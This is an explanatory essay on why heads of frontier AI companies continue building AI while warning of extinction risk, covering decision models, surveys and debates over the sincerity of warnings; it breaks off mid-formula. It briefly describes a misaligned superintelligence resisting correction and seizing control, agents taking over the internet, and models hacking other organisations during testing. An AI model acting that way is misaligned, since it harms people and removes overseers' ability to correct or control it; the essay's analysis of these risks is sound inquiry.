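# Why technology leaders accept catastrophic risks that they personally share

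## Why is it puzzling that AI leaders proceed?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, build AI systems at or near the limit of what anyone can make. Several of their leaders say that this technology could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction, yet they continue to build it. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement acknowledging the risk of extinction.

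They worry mainly about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in practically all intellectual work. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that such a system would be aligned, meaning that its goals would stay compatible with human welfare as its abilities grow. A misaligned superintelligence might resist correction and permanently take control from people, and it might kill them in the process.

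In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post that accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives, and the post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked why people at these companies are building AI if they think it might destroy the world. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, rejects the simplest answer, ignorance, because the leaders have spoken about the danger too often to be unaware of it.

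### Moral hazard and shared downside

Economists usually explain corporate recklessness as moral hazard. Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Hazard* quotes Paul Krugman, who defines it as a situation in which one person decides how much risk to take and someone else bears the cost if things go badly. For example, a company with fire insurance may take less care to prevent fires.

AI companies face plenty of ordinary moral hazard. A firm cannot pay more in damages than it has, so the victims of a large enough disaster bear the remaining losses. The legal publication Lawfare calls this AI's "judgment-proof problem". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that private firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

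Extinction is different because it is a shared downside, a loss that falls on the decision-maker as well as everyone else, with no outsider left to absorb it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, make this point in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: "If everyone dies, they die too." When an interviewer asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whether he had a bunker, he replied that nothing of the kind would help if advanced AI went wrong, Business Insider reported. The usual remedy for moral hazard is to make the person who takes the risk bear some of the loss, but here that person already bears the worst of it.

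Leaders share the risk, so self-interest should restrain them. It probably does to some extent, but less than it might seem. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising drawbridge, at a 1% risk of killing all four people in the car, including the driver. A leader's own death, or their family's, would be an even smaller share of the deaths in an AI catastrophe, which Häggström puts at eight billion.

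Figures in the economist Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) illustrate the gap between what avoiding a risk is worth to one person and what it is worth to a whole country. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to one person. For some 340 million Americans, avoiding the same risk is worth $34 trillion in total. A billionaire would surely pay far more than $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying, but nothing close to $34 trillion.

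Jones also finds that purely selfish people should support spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk, in most of the scenarios he considers. In his model, everybody pays and everybody becomes safer. A leader who abandons a project, however, bears much of the loss personally and receives only one person's share of the added safety, so Jones's result doesn't show that selfishness is enough to restrain leaders. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives an example. A developer thinks there is a 1% chance that the next model is the dangerous one. The developer cares a great deal about humanity's future, though not ten times as much as about a career, and cancelling would badly damage that career. The developer therefore deploys. For the developer to cancel, humanity's future would have to matter about a hundred times as much as what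 the developer would lose by cancelling.

### A simple decision rule

The choice has a simple form. Let p be the probability of catastrophe. Let the gain be how much better off the decision-maker is if AI goes well than if nobody builds it, and the loss how much worse off if it goes badly. Then a decision-maker who goes by expected value proceeds if

(1 − p) × gain > p × loss

which is the same as saying that p must be below gain / (gain + loss). If the loss is nine times the gain, the break-even probability is 10%. At 15% the good outcome is still much the likelier one, and the rule nonetheless says stop. That is what makes something a catastrophic tail risk: the outcome is so bad that it dominates the decision even when it is not the likeliest one.

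People put the break-even risk at very different levels. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson named 2% as the highest extinction risk he would accept from continued AI development, a number he calls his "Faust parameter". Under the rule, this treats the loss as 49 times the size of the gain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the break-even at about 97%, counting only the life expectancy of people now alive. Häggström warns against applying any such number to one product at a time. If each new model carried a separate 2% risk, the chance of survival would fall below 50% at the 35th release.

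The number of lives at stake does not by itself explain why the leader and society disagree, since the benefits of AI that goes well would also reach billions of people. Suppose such AI is worth 1 unit to an ordinary person, and death is a loss of 9. That person breaks even at a 10% risk of death, and so do eight billion such people taken together, because the headcount multiplies both the gain and the loss. The leader, however, also stands to gain money, power or a place in history that no one else would get. If that is worth 1 more unit, the leader's break-even risk rises to 2/11, or about 18%. At any risk between 10% and 18%, a self-interested leader would go ahead, while everyone else, with the same fear of death and the same view of the odds, would want the leader to stop.

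### Which probability?

So far p has been a single number, as it is in most public discussion. "P(doom)", the informal name for a person's estimate of the danger, normally refers to total risk, the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, whoever builds it. (People also differ on which outcomes count and over what period, so their figures may not be comparable.) But a leader controls only the marginal risk, the amount by which one decision to proceed changes the total.

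Suppose that total risk is 20% if a leader proceeds and 19% if the leader stops while rivals carry on. Using the same units as before:

| | Total risk | Value to the leader | Value to anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds it | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| The leader stops, rivals continue | 19% | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| The leader proceeds | 20% | −0.2 | −1.0 |

Judged by total risk, the leader should stop, since 20% is above the 18% break-even. The leader would be better off if nobody built the technology at all. But if rivals will continue regardless, that option is gone, and proceeding beats stopping by 0.7. The additional point of risk costs the leader only 0.1, and the chance of the private prize is worth 0.8. Everybody else also loses 0.1, and there are eight billion of them. So a leader can sincerely dread the technology, count their own death in full, and still go ahead. (In formal race models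 Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, likewise finds that players who count their own loss deploy too early.)

The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on the 19%. That figure depends on what rivals would do, which nobody can observe in advance. If the rivals are more careless, the risk when they build the technology instead might be 22%. Then marginal risk is negative, and everyone, including the leader, is safer if the leader proceeds. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes roughly this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that declining to build the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. That reasoning makes the world more dangerous if the true figure is 19% and safer if it is 22%. The decision therefore depends on the leader's own estimate of the rivals,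 and the leader has an obvious interest in thinking poorly of them.

Marginal reasoning has a second weakness when several companies use it at once. Each may be right that its own withdrawal would lower the risk by only a point, even if all of them withdrawing would lower it by nearly the full 20. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says that if companies include their competitors' expected systems in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) raises a similar concern about shifting baselines. If each new model is acceptable as long as it is only slightly worse than what already exists, absolute risk can rise unnoticed.

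This reasoning appears in company policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one safety framework that reserves its critical threshold for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Taken literally, that wording would exclude a model that only matches a rival's dangerous ability.

It is also possible that p is not fixed. Amodei objects to picturing AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk depends heavily on how developers train and test their systems, and on whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. This seems correct, and it means that a choice between proceeding and stopping leaves out the option of proceeding more slowly. The puzzle remains, however, because a leader who can lower p by taking more time still has to explain the speed they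 chose.

### Sorting the explanations

Each proposed explanation for the leaders' behaviour changes some part of the decision.

Some explanations concern how likely the leader thinks a catastrophe is. A leader may have studied the evidence and concluded that the danger is smaller than critics think. Or the leader may be overconfident. Psychologists distinguish three forms of overconfidence: thinking one's ability, control or chance of success greater than it is (overestimation), wrongly thinking oneself better than others, such as rival developers (overplacement), and being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate (overprecision). The illusion of control, which is believing that one influences an outcome more than one does, would also lower the leader's estimate. So would a motivated belief, which a person holds partly because it is pleasant or useful. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some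 leaders state a high probability without really expecting the event in the way that a person crossing a road expects traffic. They offer this as a guess, and it is hard to see how an outsider could check it.

Other explanations keep p the same but change how the leader values the outcomes. The leader may expect an enormous gain, such as cured diseases or personal power. Competitive framing, or seeing a choice as a contest to be won, adds to the gain because the leader also values being ahead of rivals. The leader may also see the loss as smaller. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the training method called reinforcement learning, has publicly asked whether it would be so bad if AI replaced humanity, though few people in the field go that far.

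Race logic is the argument that stopping is pointless or harmful because a rival will build the technology anyway. Elon Musk, who founded xAI after years of warning about AI, said in 2025 that he had come to believe AI would be developed with or without him, and that he would rather take part than watch. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that race logic is part of the explanation but doubt that it is the main part. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that researchers now cite competition with China, which was not the reason people gave when OpenAI began. A reason adopted after the decision can't have caused it, though it may still be a good reason to continue.

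The last group concerns who makes the decision. A selection effect is a pattern among leaders that comes from who becomes and remains a leader, rather than from how leading changes them. Imagine five capable people who would each decline to start an AI company if they put the risk above 10%. Their estimates are 5%, 15%, 25%, 40% and 60%, so only the first starts one. This is the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several actors can take a step alone, the most optimistic one decides, so the step happens too often. Ordinary variation in their estimates is enough to cause this, even if none of the five is vain or greedy. Häggström's list of possible explanations (someone else will do it anyway, it matters that our company gets there first, we can handle the danger, the market rewards it) doesn't include selection, though his account of rival companies founded out of distrust in one another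 is compatible with it.

These explanations can all be true at once, even of one person. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes a sentence in which Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states must not build AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes AI can be built safely. These reasons concern, in order, the effect of stopping, the size of the gain and the value of p. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, disputes the first in particular. He thinks an early pause could help bring about an international agreement, so stopping could change what rivals do.

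Häggström insists that explaining a behaviour does not excuse it. He compares acting on race logic and market incentives to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, the textbook game in which both players end up worse off if each chooses selfishly. Similarly, finding that a leader is overconfident, or rose to the top because of unusual optimism, would be a reason to distrust that leader's estimate of p, but would not show that it is wrong.

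## What do AI leaders believe about the danger?

AI leaders' decision to build the technology is puzzling only if they believe their own warnings about it, and people disagree sharply about whether they do. The public record of their views goes back more than a decade, but it contains few numbers, and those often measure different things.

### The record

In February 2015, nearly a year before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman opened a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, by calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. That June he said in a conference interview that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Shin (2023) takes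 this as at least partly a joke. But Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, reports that Altman said in the same interview he would put perhaps $100 billion into AI safety if he were Barack Obama.

As head of OpenAI, Altman has sounded alarmed at some times and cheerful at others. In January 2023 he described the worst case as "lights-out for all of us" and the best case as so good that anyone talking about it sounds crazy (Fortune, 2023). By that November he was saying he didn't think everyone would go extinct. His September 2024 essay on AI's future didn't mention extinction, according to *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*

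In May 2023, between those remarks, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement is one sentence long: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisation confirmed signatories by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. Signing committed them to less than people often assume, because the statement contains neither a probability of extinction nor a request to stop building AI. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it as easily as one who puts it at 50%.

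Some people at or near the top of the field have given numbers:

| Speaker | Date | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2023 | 10–25% | Something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
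| Elon Musk, xAI | Before September 2026 | Up to 20% | AI catastrophe, with no closer definition |
| Evan Hubinger, a research lead at Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction within the next decade |

Yudkowsky and Soares quote the first two in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, and the last two come from Axios. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Amodei gave the 25% figure when the interviewer asked for his P(doom), which Axios defines as the chance that AI destroys humanity. He said that he hated the term and answered in vaguer words. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* reports that he gave the other 75% to things going "really, really well", which leaves no probability for outcomes in between. It interprets the 25% as including misuse and threats to society's systems as well as existential risks.

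So Amodei has not put the chance of extinction at 25%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad routes to catastrophe: people turning very powerful AI into a weapon, and people losing control of it. Only extinction would be sure to kill the leaders of AI companies along with everyone else. A pandemic engineered with AI's help that killed a billion people would be a civilisation-scale catastrophe, but seven billion others would survive, quite possibly including the head of an AI company.

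The warnings became more urgent in 2026. In a January essay, Amodei warned of damage to civilisation unless people intervened quickly and well, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. That month he and Hassabis said at the World Economic Forum that they would favour a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). In September Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Jacob Coxon's resignation post and said that the company still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. Days later Amodei said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports this warning and Altman's comment that development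 "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

Several of these warnings are conditional. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board that September, wrote that he expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that he also saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. The first remark implies a danger above 50%, but only if nobody solves the problem in time. A leader can hold the same conditional view and still estimate the total risk at 10% if they expect somebody to solve it.

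### Leaders who reject the danger

Many of the richest and most powerful people in technology don't believe AI poses a catastrophic risk. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train large AI models, said in 2023 that he had never worried about AI and compared it to a microwave. Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* found in late 2024 that Musk was the only current head of a Big Tech firm to have said explicitly that AI threatens human existence. Zuckerberg has since published an AI manifesto, which Platformer criticises for treating safety as a question of who holds power rather than whether anyone can control the systems.

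Others reject the argument as well as the conclusion. According to Fortune (2024), the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm has put money into OpenAI and xAI, has called AI safety critics "a cult". Critics tell Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu that their work at the AI company Mechanize will destroy the world. In their reply, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), the three complain that the safety community has no standard argument or single text to answer.

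These people may be wrong, and some of them have a financial stake in being right. But they don't believe they are accepting a catastrophic risk, which is enough to explain why they build AI. The question of why leaders would knowingly accept such a risk applies mainly to those at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

The puzzle would also disappear for those four companies if their leaders didn't mean what they say about the danger. The media scholar Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, and that investors want to hear that the product is powerful. An AI that could wipe out civilisation could presumably also handle routine tasks such as email. Serazio allows that the danger may be real and that the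 sales effect may be unintended.

A second version concerns regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. If only a few careful firms can be trusted with dangerous AI, those firms benefit greatly. In 2025 Amodei called the claim that he wanted to control the industry in this way an "outrageous lie" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*).

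Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, considers all such theories plainly false. He argues first that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's highest prize for their work on deep learning, both began warning the public in 2023, and Hinton left Google to do so. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

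Alexander also argues that the warnings came before the companies. In October 2013, Amodei was debating with Yudkowsky and others how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. He didn't work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he worried about an arms race in which safety would slide, and he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, to look for ways to avoid one. Hedley later told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to the question of how the company would win.

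The early dates are strong evidence in Amodei's case, because it is hard to see what commercial motive he could have had in 2013. They are weaker evidence for Altman. In 2015 he ran a start-up investment firm and was about to co-found an AI laboratory, and Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that an executive who called AI a threat to the world at that time could attract tens of millions of dollars from funders who sincerely believed it. The resignations show that people with inside knowledge can believe in the danger enough to make sacrifices over it, but they don't show whether those who stayed believe in it as strongly.

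Lobbying is another way to test whether the warnings are sincere. A company that used talk of extinction to obtain protective rules should support those rules when legislators propose them. Anthropic backed a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, which fits both a sincere wish for regulation and an attempt at regulatory capture. OpenAI and Google fought an AI safety bill in California, which makes little sense if they wanted capture. Huang and Zuckerberg have not joined in the doomsday talk, which suggests that it doesn't benefit the whole industry. It could still benefit some companies, because companies in different positions can profit from different messages. A firm that sells the most capable model may gain from public awe, while a chip supplier would rather everyone stayed calm.

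So Amodei, at least, seems unlikely to be entirely insincere about the danger. Serazio's milder claim could still be right, since a true warning can also be good advertising. But that claim doesn't explain why a leader who believes AI could kill everyone, and profits from saying so, would still build it.

### Do leaders half-believe it?

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that what people say aloud, what they tell themselves and what they expect to happen can differ. Their main evidence is the tone of remarks such as Altman's about the end of the world and great companies. They use the economist Bryan Caplan's phrase "missing mood" to describe the absence of grief or horror in such remarks. They guess that some executives had heard the arguments and didn't want to look foolish by dismissing them, and that joking let them sound both visionary and unworried.

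Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about Amodei, who presented a 10–25% risk of catastrophe as a 75–90% chance that everything goes fine. Bridge engineers generally aim for a risk of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. A 10% risk is ten thousand times that limit. They call this scope neglect, the failure of people's feelings to grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. In a 2006 essay, Yudkowsky observed that people who would be horrified to hear from a doctor that their child had cancer will discuss human extinction calmly. He thought the idea of extinction triggered a separate way of thinking, in which people respond to a description and lose sight of the deaths it describes.

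If they are right, the decision rule has two values of p, the one a leader states and the one the leader acts on. A leader might sincerely say 20% in an interview but act as though the risk were 1%. The decision could then be explained without assuming an enormous prize.

It's a plausible account of how minds work, but tone is poor evidence for it. People who deal with deadly risks every day, such as surgeons, often talk about them calmly. Axios notes that inside an AI company, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, which is different from expecting one death in ten. Altman's joke is also a weaker example than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. They say the remark shows no drive to act on the danger, but he made his $100 billion proposal in the same interview, and the sober blog post had appeared four months earlier.

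People's sacrifices are better evidence of what they believe than how they sound. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) counted at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology, so people who hear the arguments inside these companies can act on them. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support tools for slowing AI development, though signing is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. Most of the people who state these risks keep their jobs. They may only half believe in the danger, but they may also believe in it completely and stay because they think that leaving would change nothing or that their work makes AI safer.

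Half-belief is a particularly poor explanation for one of Musk's statements. He said in 2025 that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the chance that it wouldn't, because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. He had apparently pictured the bad outcome and made some peace with it. His acceptance reflects what he values, so imagining the outcome more vividly would not change it.

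### Do leaders see lower odds than other people?

The remaining possibility is that leaders mean what they say and think the danger is smaller than their critics do. They obviously rate it lower than the harshest critics, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, do. Christiano also once spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level.

Compared with the wider field, however, the leaders look rather worried. The largest series of surveys comes from Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, who question researchers with papers at the main AI conferences. Alexander reports that in their 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, over half put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 10% or more. Most respondents were academics with no company ties. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gives the distribution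 of 1,321 researchers' answers to a question about existential risk from AI. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

A median of 5% means that at least half of those 1,321 people answered 5% or less, so the two results can't describe the same group answering the same question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), an earlier survey in the series, asked separately about extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances in general, from human inability to control AI, and from AI advances within the next 100 years. Depending on the wording, 41% to 51% of respondents put the chance above 10%. On any of these measures, Amodei's 25% and Musk's 20% are higher than the typical researcher's estimate, though Amodei's covers a broader range of disasters.

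Critics have attacked the surveys themselves. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects them with effective altruism, a movement that its critics accuse of drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. When a team at University College London instead asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI, existential risk was not their main concern, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. The results are compatible, because someone can think there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone and still name misinformation first, since it is happening now. But Alexander's claim that unaffiliated experts are just as concerned fits the probabilities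 they state better than it fits what worries them most.

Professional forecasters have been much less worried. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier prediction contests. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist at 3%. The tournament ended shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so these estimates don't reflect any later progress. Researchers, at least, now seem fairly worried. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of those in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

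### Why do informed people disagree so much?

Estimates of the risk run from under 1% to over 80%, partly because experts in AI are often not experts in AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled machine-learning researchers had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. The least worried researchers were also the least familiar with such ideas. This doesn't show that learning about the ideas causes worry, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about them.

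Ignorance can't explain all of the disagreement about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes a project that brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The two groups spent weeks reading and arguing, but by the end the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still about 20%, and the sceptics' was still about 0.1%. Different expectations about the years before 2030 explained little of this gap. The groups started with different assumptions about how fast the world changes and how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs, and no event in the near future would settle those.

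So a leader can honestly hold an unusual view of the danger after careful study, and keep it through months of good arguments from the other side. Hinton's own estimates have varied. Axios gives 10–20% for extinction, while Alexander quotes a range of 10–50%. There is so little evidence to constrain an estimate that two honest people can easily differ by a factor of ten, and someone with a reason to prefer one end of the range can easily settle there.

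### Is a lower estimate enough?

A lower estimate of the risk fully explains the behaviour of a leader who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1%, but it explains much less if the leader puts it at 10% or 25%. By the decision rule, a leader who puts it at 25% and would hate extinction more than three times as much as they would enjoy success should stop, if stopping would remove the risk.

Whether a leader should proceed depends on which outcomes the risk figure covers. Suppose again that success is worth 1 unit and extinction is a loss of 9. If all of a 25% risk is extinction, the expected loss is 2.25 units and the expected gain is 0.75, so the leader should stop. If extinction makes up only 5 of the 25 points, and the other 20 cover disasters that the leader would survive, each a loss of 1 unit, the expected loss falls to 0.65 and proceeding is slightly better than stopping. Amodei has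 not published any such split, and his two figures are compatible with many. A headline percentage is therefore not enough to judge whether the person who gave it is being reckless, even by that person's own standards.

Under most plausible splits, leaders still accept more danger than an ordinary person would. Axios remarks that almost nobody would board a plane with these odds. Leaders accept the risk partly because they think catastrophe is less likely than Yudkowsky does, but a leader who puts the odds at 10% or more must also expect a very large gain or believe that stopping would barely change the total risk.

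### How could denial spread among rivals?

Estimates that nobody can check leave room for motivated belief. *Groupthink*, by the economist Roland Bénabou (2013), gives a reason why a shared danger may sometimes encourage denial, even though wishful thinkers who are mistaken about extinction would die too.

In his model, several people work on a joint project and receive news about whether it is any good. Each can take bad news in or put it out of mind. People care about the eventual result, and they also live with their expectations in the meantime, so hope is pleasant and dread is not. Denial spares a person the dread. Its price is that they keep putting effort into a bad project. Written simply, each person's eventual payoff is

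θ × (α × own effort + (1 − α) × others' average effort)

where θ is the value of the project and α is the share of the result that depends on one's own effort. When θ is negative, everybody's effort makes things worse, and when α is small, most of the damage comes from other people.

Take a project whose full harm to each person is 10 units, of which 2 come from that person's own effort and 8 from everyone else's. Let dread cost half as much as the harm a person expects. After bad news, the totals are as follows (they leave out the pleasure of false hope, which would make denial somewhat more attractive throughout):

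| | Face the news and stop | Deny it and continue |
|---|---|---|
| Others stop | 0 | −2 |
| Others continue | −12 (8 harm, 4 dread) | −10 (8 harm, 2 own mistake) |

If the others stop, the news is harmless to anyone who accepts it, and denial is merely a mistake. If the others continue, the 8 units of harm will arrive whatever this person does. Accepting the truth then prevents 2 units of harm but causes 4 units of dread, so denial is the better choice. The same people with the same evidence can therefore settle into shared realism or shared delusion, and each state sustains itself. Bénabou calls the second "mutually assured delusion". The effect reverses when other people's denial does good, for instance when overconfident colleagues work harder on a project that is still worth something. The truth is then easier to bear, so some people's denial makes others less inclined to deny it.

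AI companies fit the harmful case well. If a leader believes that rivals will build a dangerous system regardless, neither resigning nor moving away will protect the leader or the leader's children. The rivals' persistence changes what it makes sense to do in a race, and in Bénabou's model it also changes what a person can stand to believe. The model also implies that realism and denial both spread from the top of a hierarchy down, because a leader's decisions affect the staff more than the staff's decisions affect the leader.

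Bénabou's model doesn't fully fit AI leaders. People in the model either accept bad news or suppress it, but a leader who publicly puts the risk at 25% has clearly accepted much of it. A weaker form of the same process might lead someone who would otherwise estimate 40% to believe 20%, or it might leave the estimate unchanged and distort a related belief, such as how careful their own company is. A mathematical model can prove that collective denial is possible among otherwise sensible people, but not that any particular group is in denial.

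### What would tell honest disagreement from motivated belief?

Continued disagreement after long discussion is not in itself evidence of bias. The forecasters and experts who argued for weeks had no AI company to protect, and they barely changed their views either.

Changes in leaders' estimates over time are more informative. An honest estimate can rise or fall with the evidence, but one biased by self-interest should fall as a person's stake grows. Altman sounded more optimistic in public between 2015 and 2024, as OpenAI became valuable. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* attributes the change mainly to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, but accepts that his views may really have changed as AI developed. ChatGPT mostly did what people asked, which an honest person could take as evidence that the danger was lower. Amodei's estimate went from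 10–25% to 25% while Anthropic grew enormously, so if his stake was lowering his estimate, something else outweighed it.

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked into other organisations during testing, and by mid-September the heads of both companies wanted to slow development. Their reaction is some evidence that they are not in denial about the danger, though public pressure after Coxon's post would also have pushed them towards a slowdown.

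Comparing leaders with people who have no stake is hard because worried people are more likely to leave. Kokotajlo's 80% is well above any leader's figure, and Christiano's "50/50" matches only the top of Legg's range. Both men had left OpenAI, but the gap could exist even if money and status never changed anyone's mind. Following one person in and out of a job is a cleaner comparison. Christiano's return to OpenAI is a single case, and he was still warning about a permanent loss of control in the week he joined its board. Hubinger put extinction at over 10% while working at Anthropic, so working there evidently doesn't force people to be optimistic.

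Leaders could make the question easier to answer by writing down which test results would raise their estimate, and by how much, before anyone knows the results. Another way to investigate it follows from Bénabou's model. A binding agreement that held every rival back would be a legitimate reason for anyone to lower their estimate of the total risk, but it would not change how hard it is to align a superintelligence. If leaders began to call alignment harder soon after such an agreement, with no new technical findings, it would suggest that they had avoided thinking about the difficulty while they saw no way out.

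## Can the gamble make sense for a leader personally?

Suppose a leader puts the chance of extinction at 20%, is right about it, and goes ahead anyway. In selfish terms, this makes sense only if success would benefit the leader a great deal, most obviously through a much longer life. Philosophers and economists have modeled what a person would have to want for the gamble to be worth taking. There is no evidence that any AI leader reasons using these models, and Bostrom published the best-known one only in early 2026.

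### Launch now or never

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for otherwise fatal heart disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine changes radically. He thinks a well-aligned superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing.

His simplest model counts only years of life. An average person has about 40 left. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a yearly death rate of around 0.07%, and somebody who kept that rate for good would live another 1,400 years on average. Let p be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching gives an expected (1 − p) × 1,400 years and never launching gives 40, so launching raises life expectancy if

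p < 1 − 40/1,400

which is about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

If success makes the rest of a person's life k times as valuable, the highest risk worth accepting is 1 − 1/k. That limit is 97% for a 35-fold improvement and 50% for a doubling. At a 20% risk, success needs to make the leader's remaining life only 25% more valuable to break even.

The 97% therefore depends on treating 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40, and many people wouldn't. Bostrom accepts that few would stake their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years. Somebody who thinks a very long life is at most twice as good as a normal one would accept no more than a 50% risk of death, however long medicine could keep them alive. But even 50% is well above the 10–25% chance that Amodei has given for a civilisation-scale catastrophe. If the only options were to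 go ahead now or never, a selfish leader with ordinary preferences could accept the risks that leaders talk about.

### Launch now or later

Leaders can also wait. A year's delay gives researchers time to make the system safer, though the leader might die of something else in the meantime. Let m be the leader's chance of dying in the coming year, and let d be the amount by which a year of safety work cuts the risk. Launching now gives a 1 − p chance of reaching the long life. Waiting a year gives (1 − m) × (1 − p + d). So waiting is better if

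d > (1 − p) × m / (1 − m)

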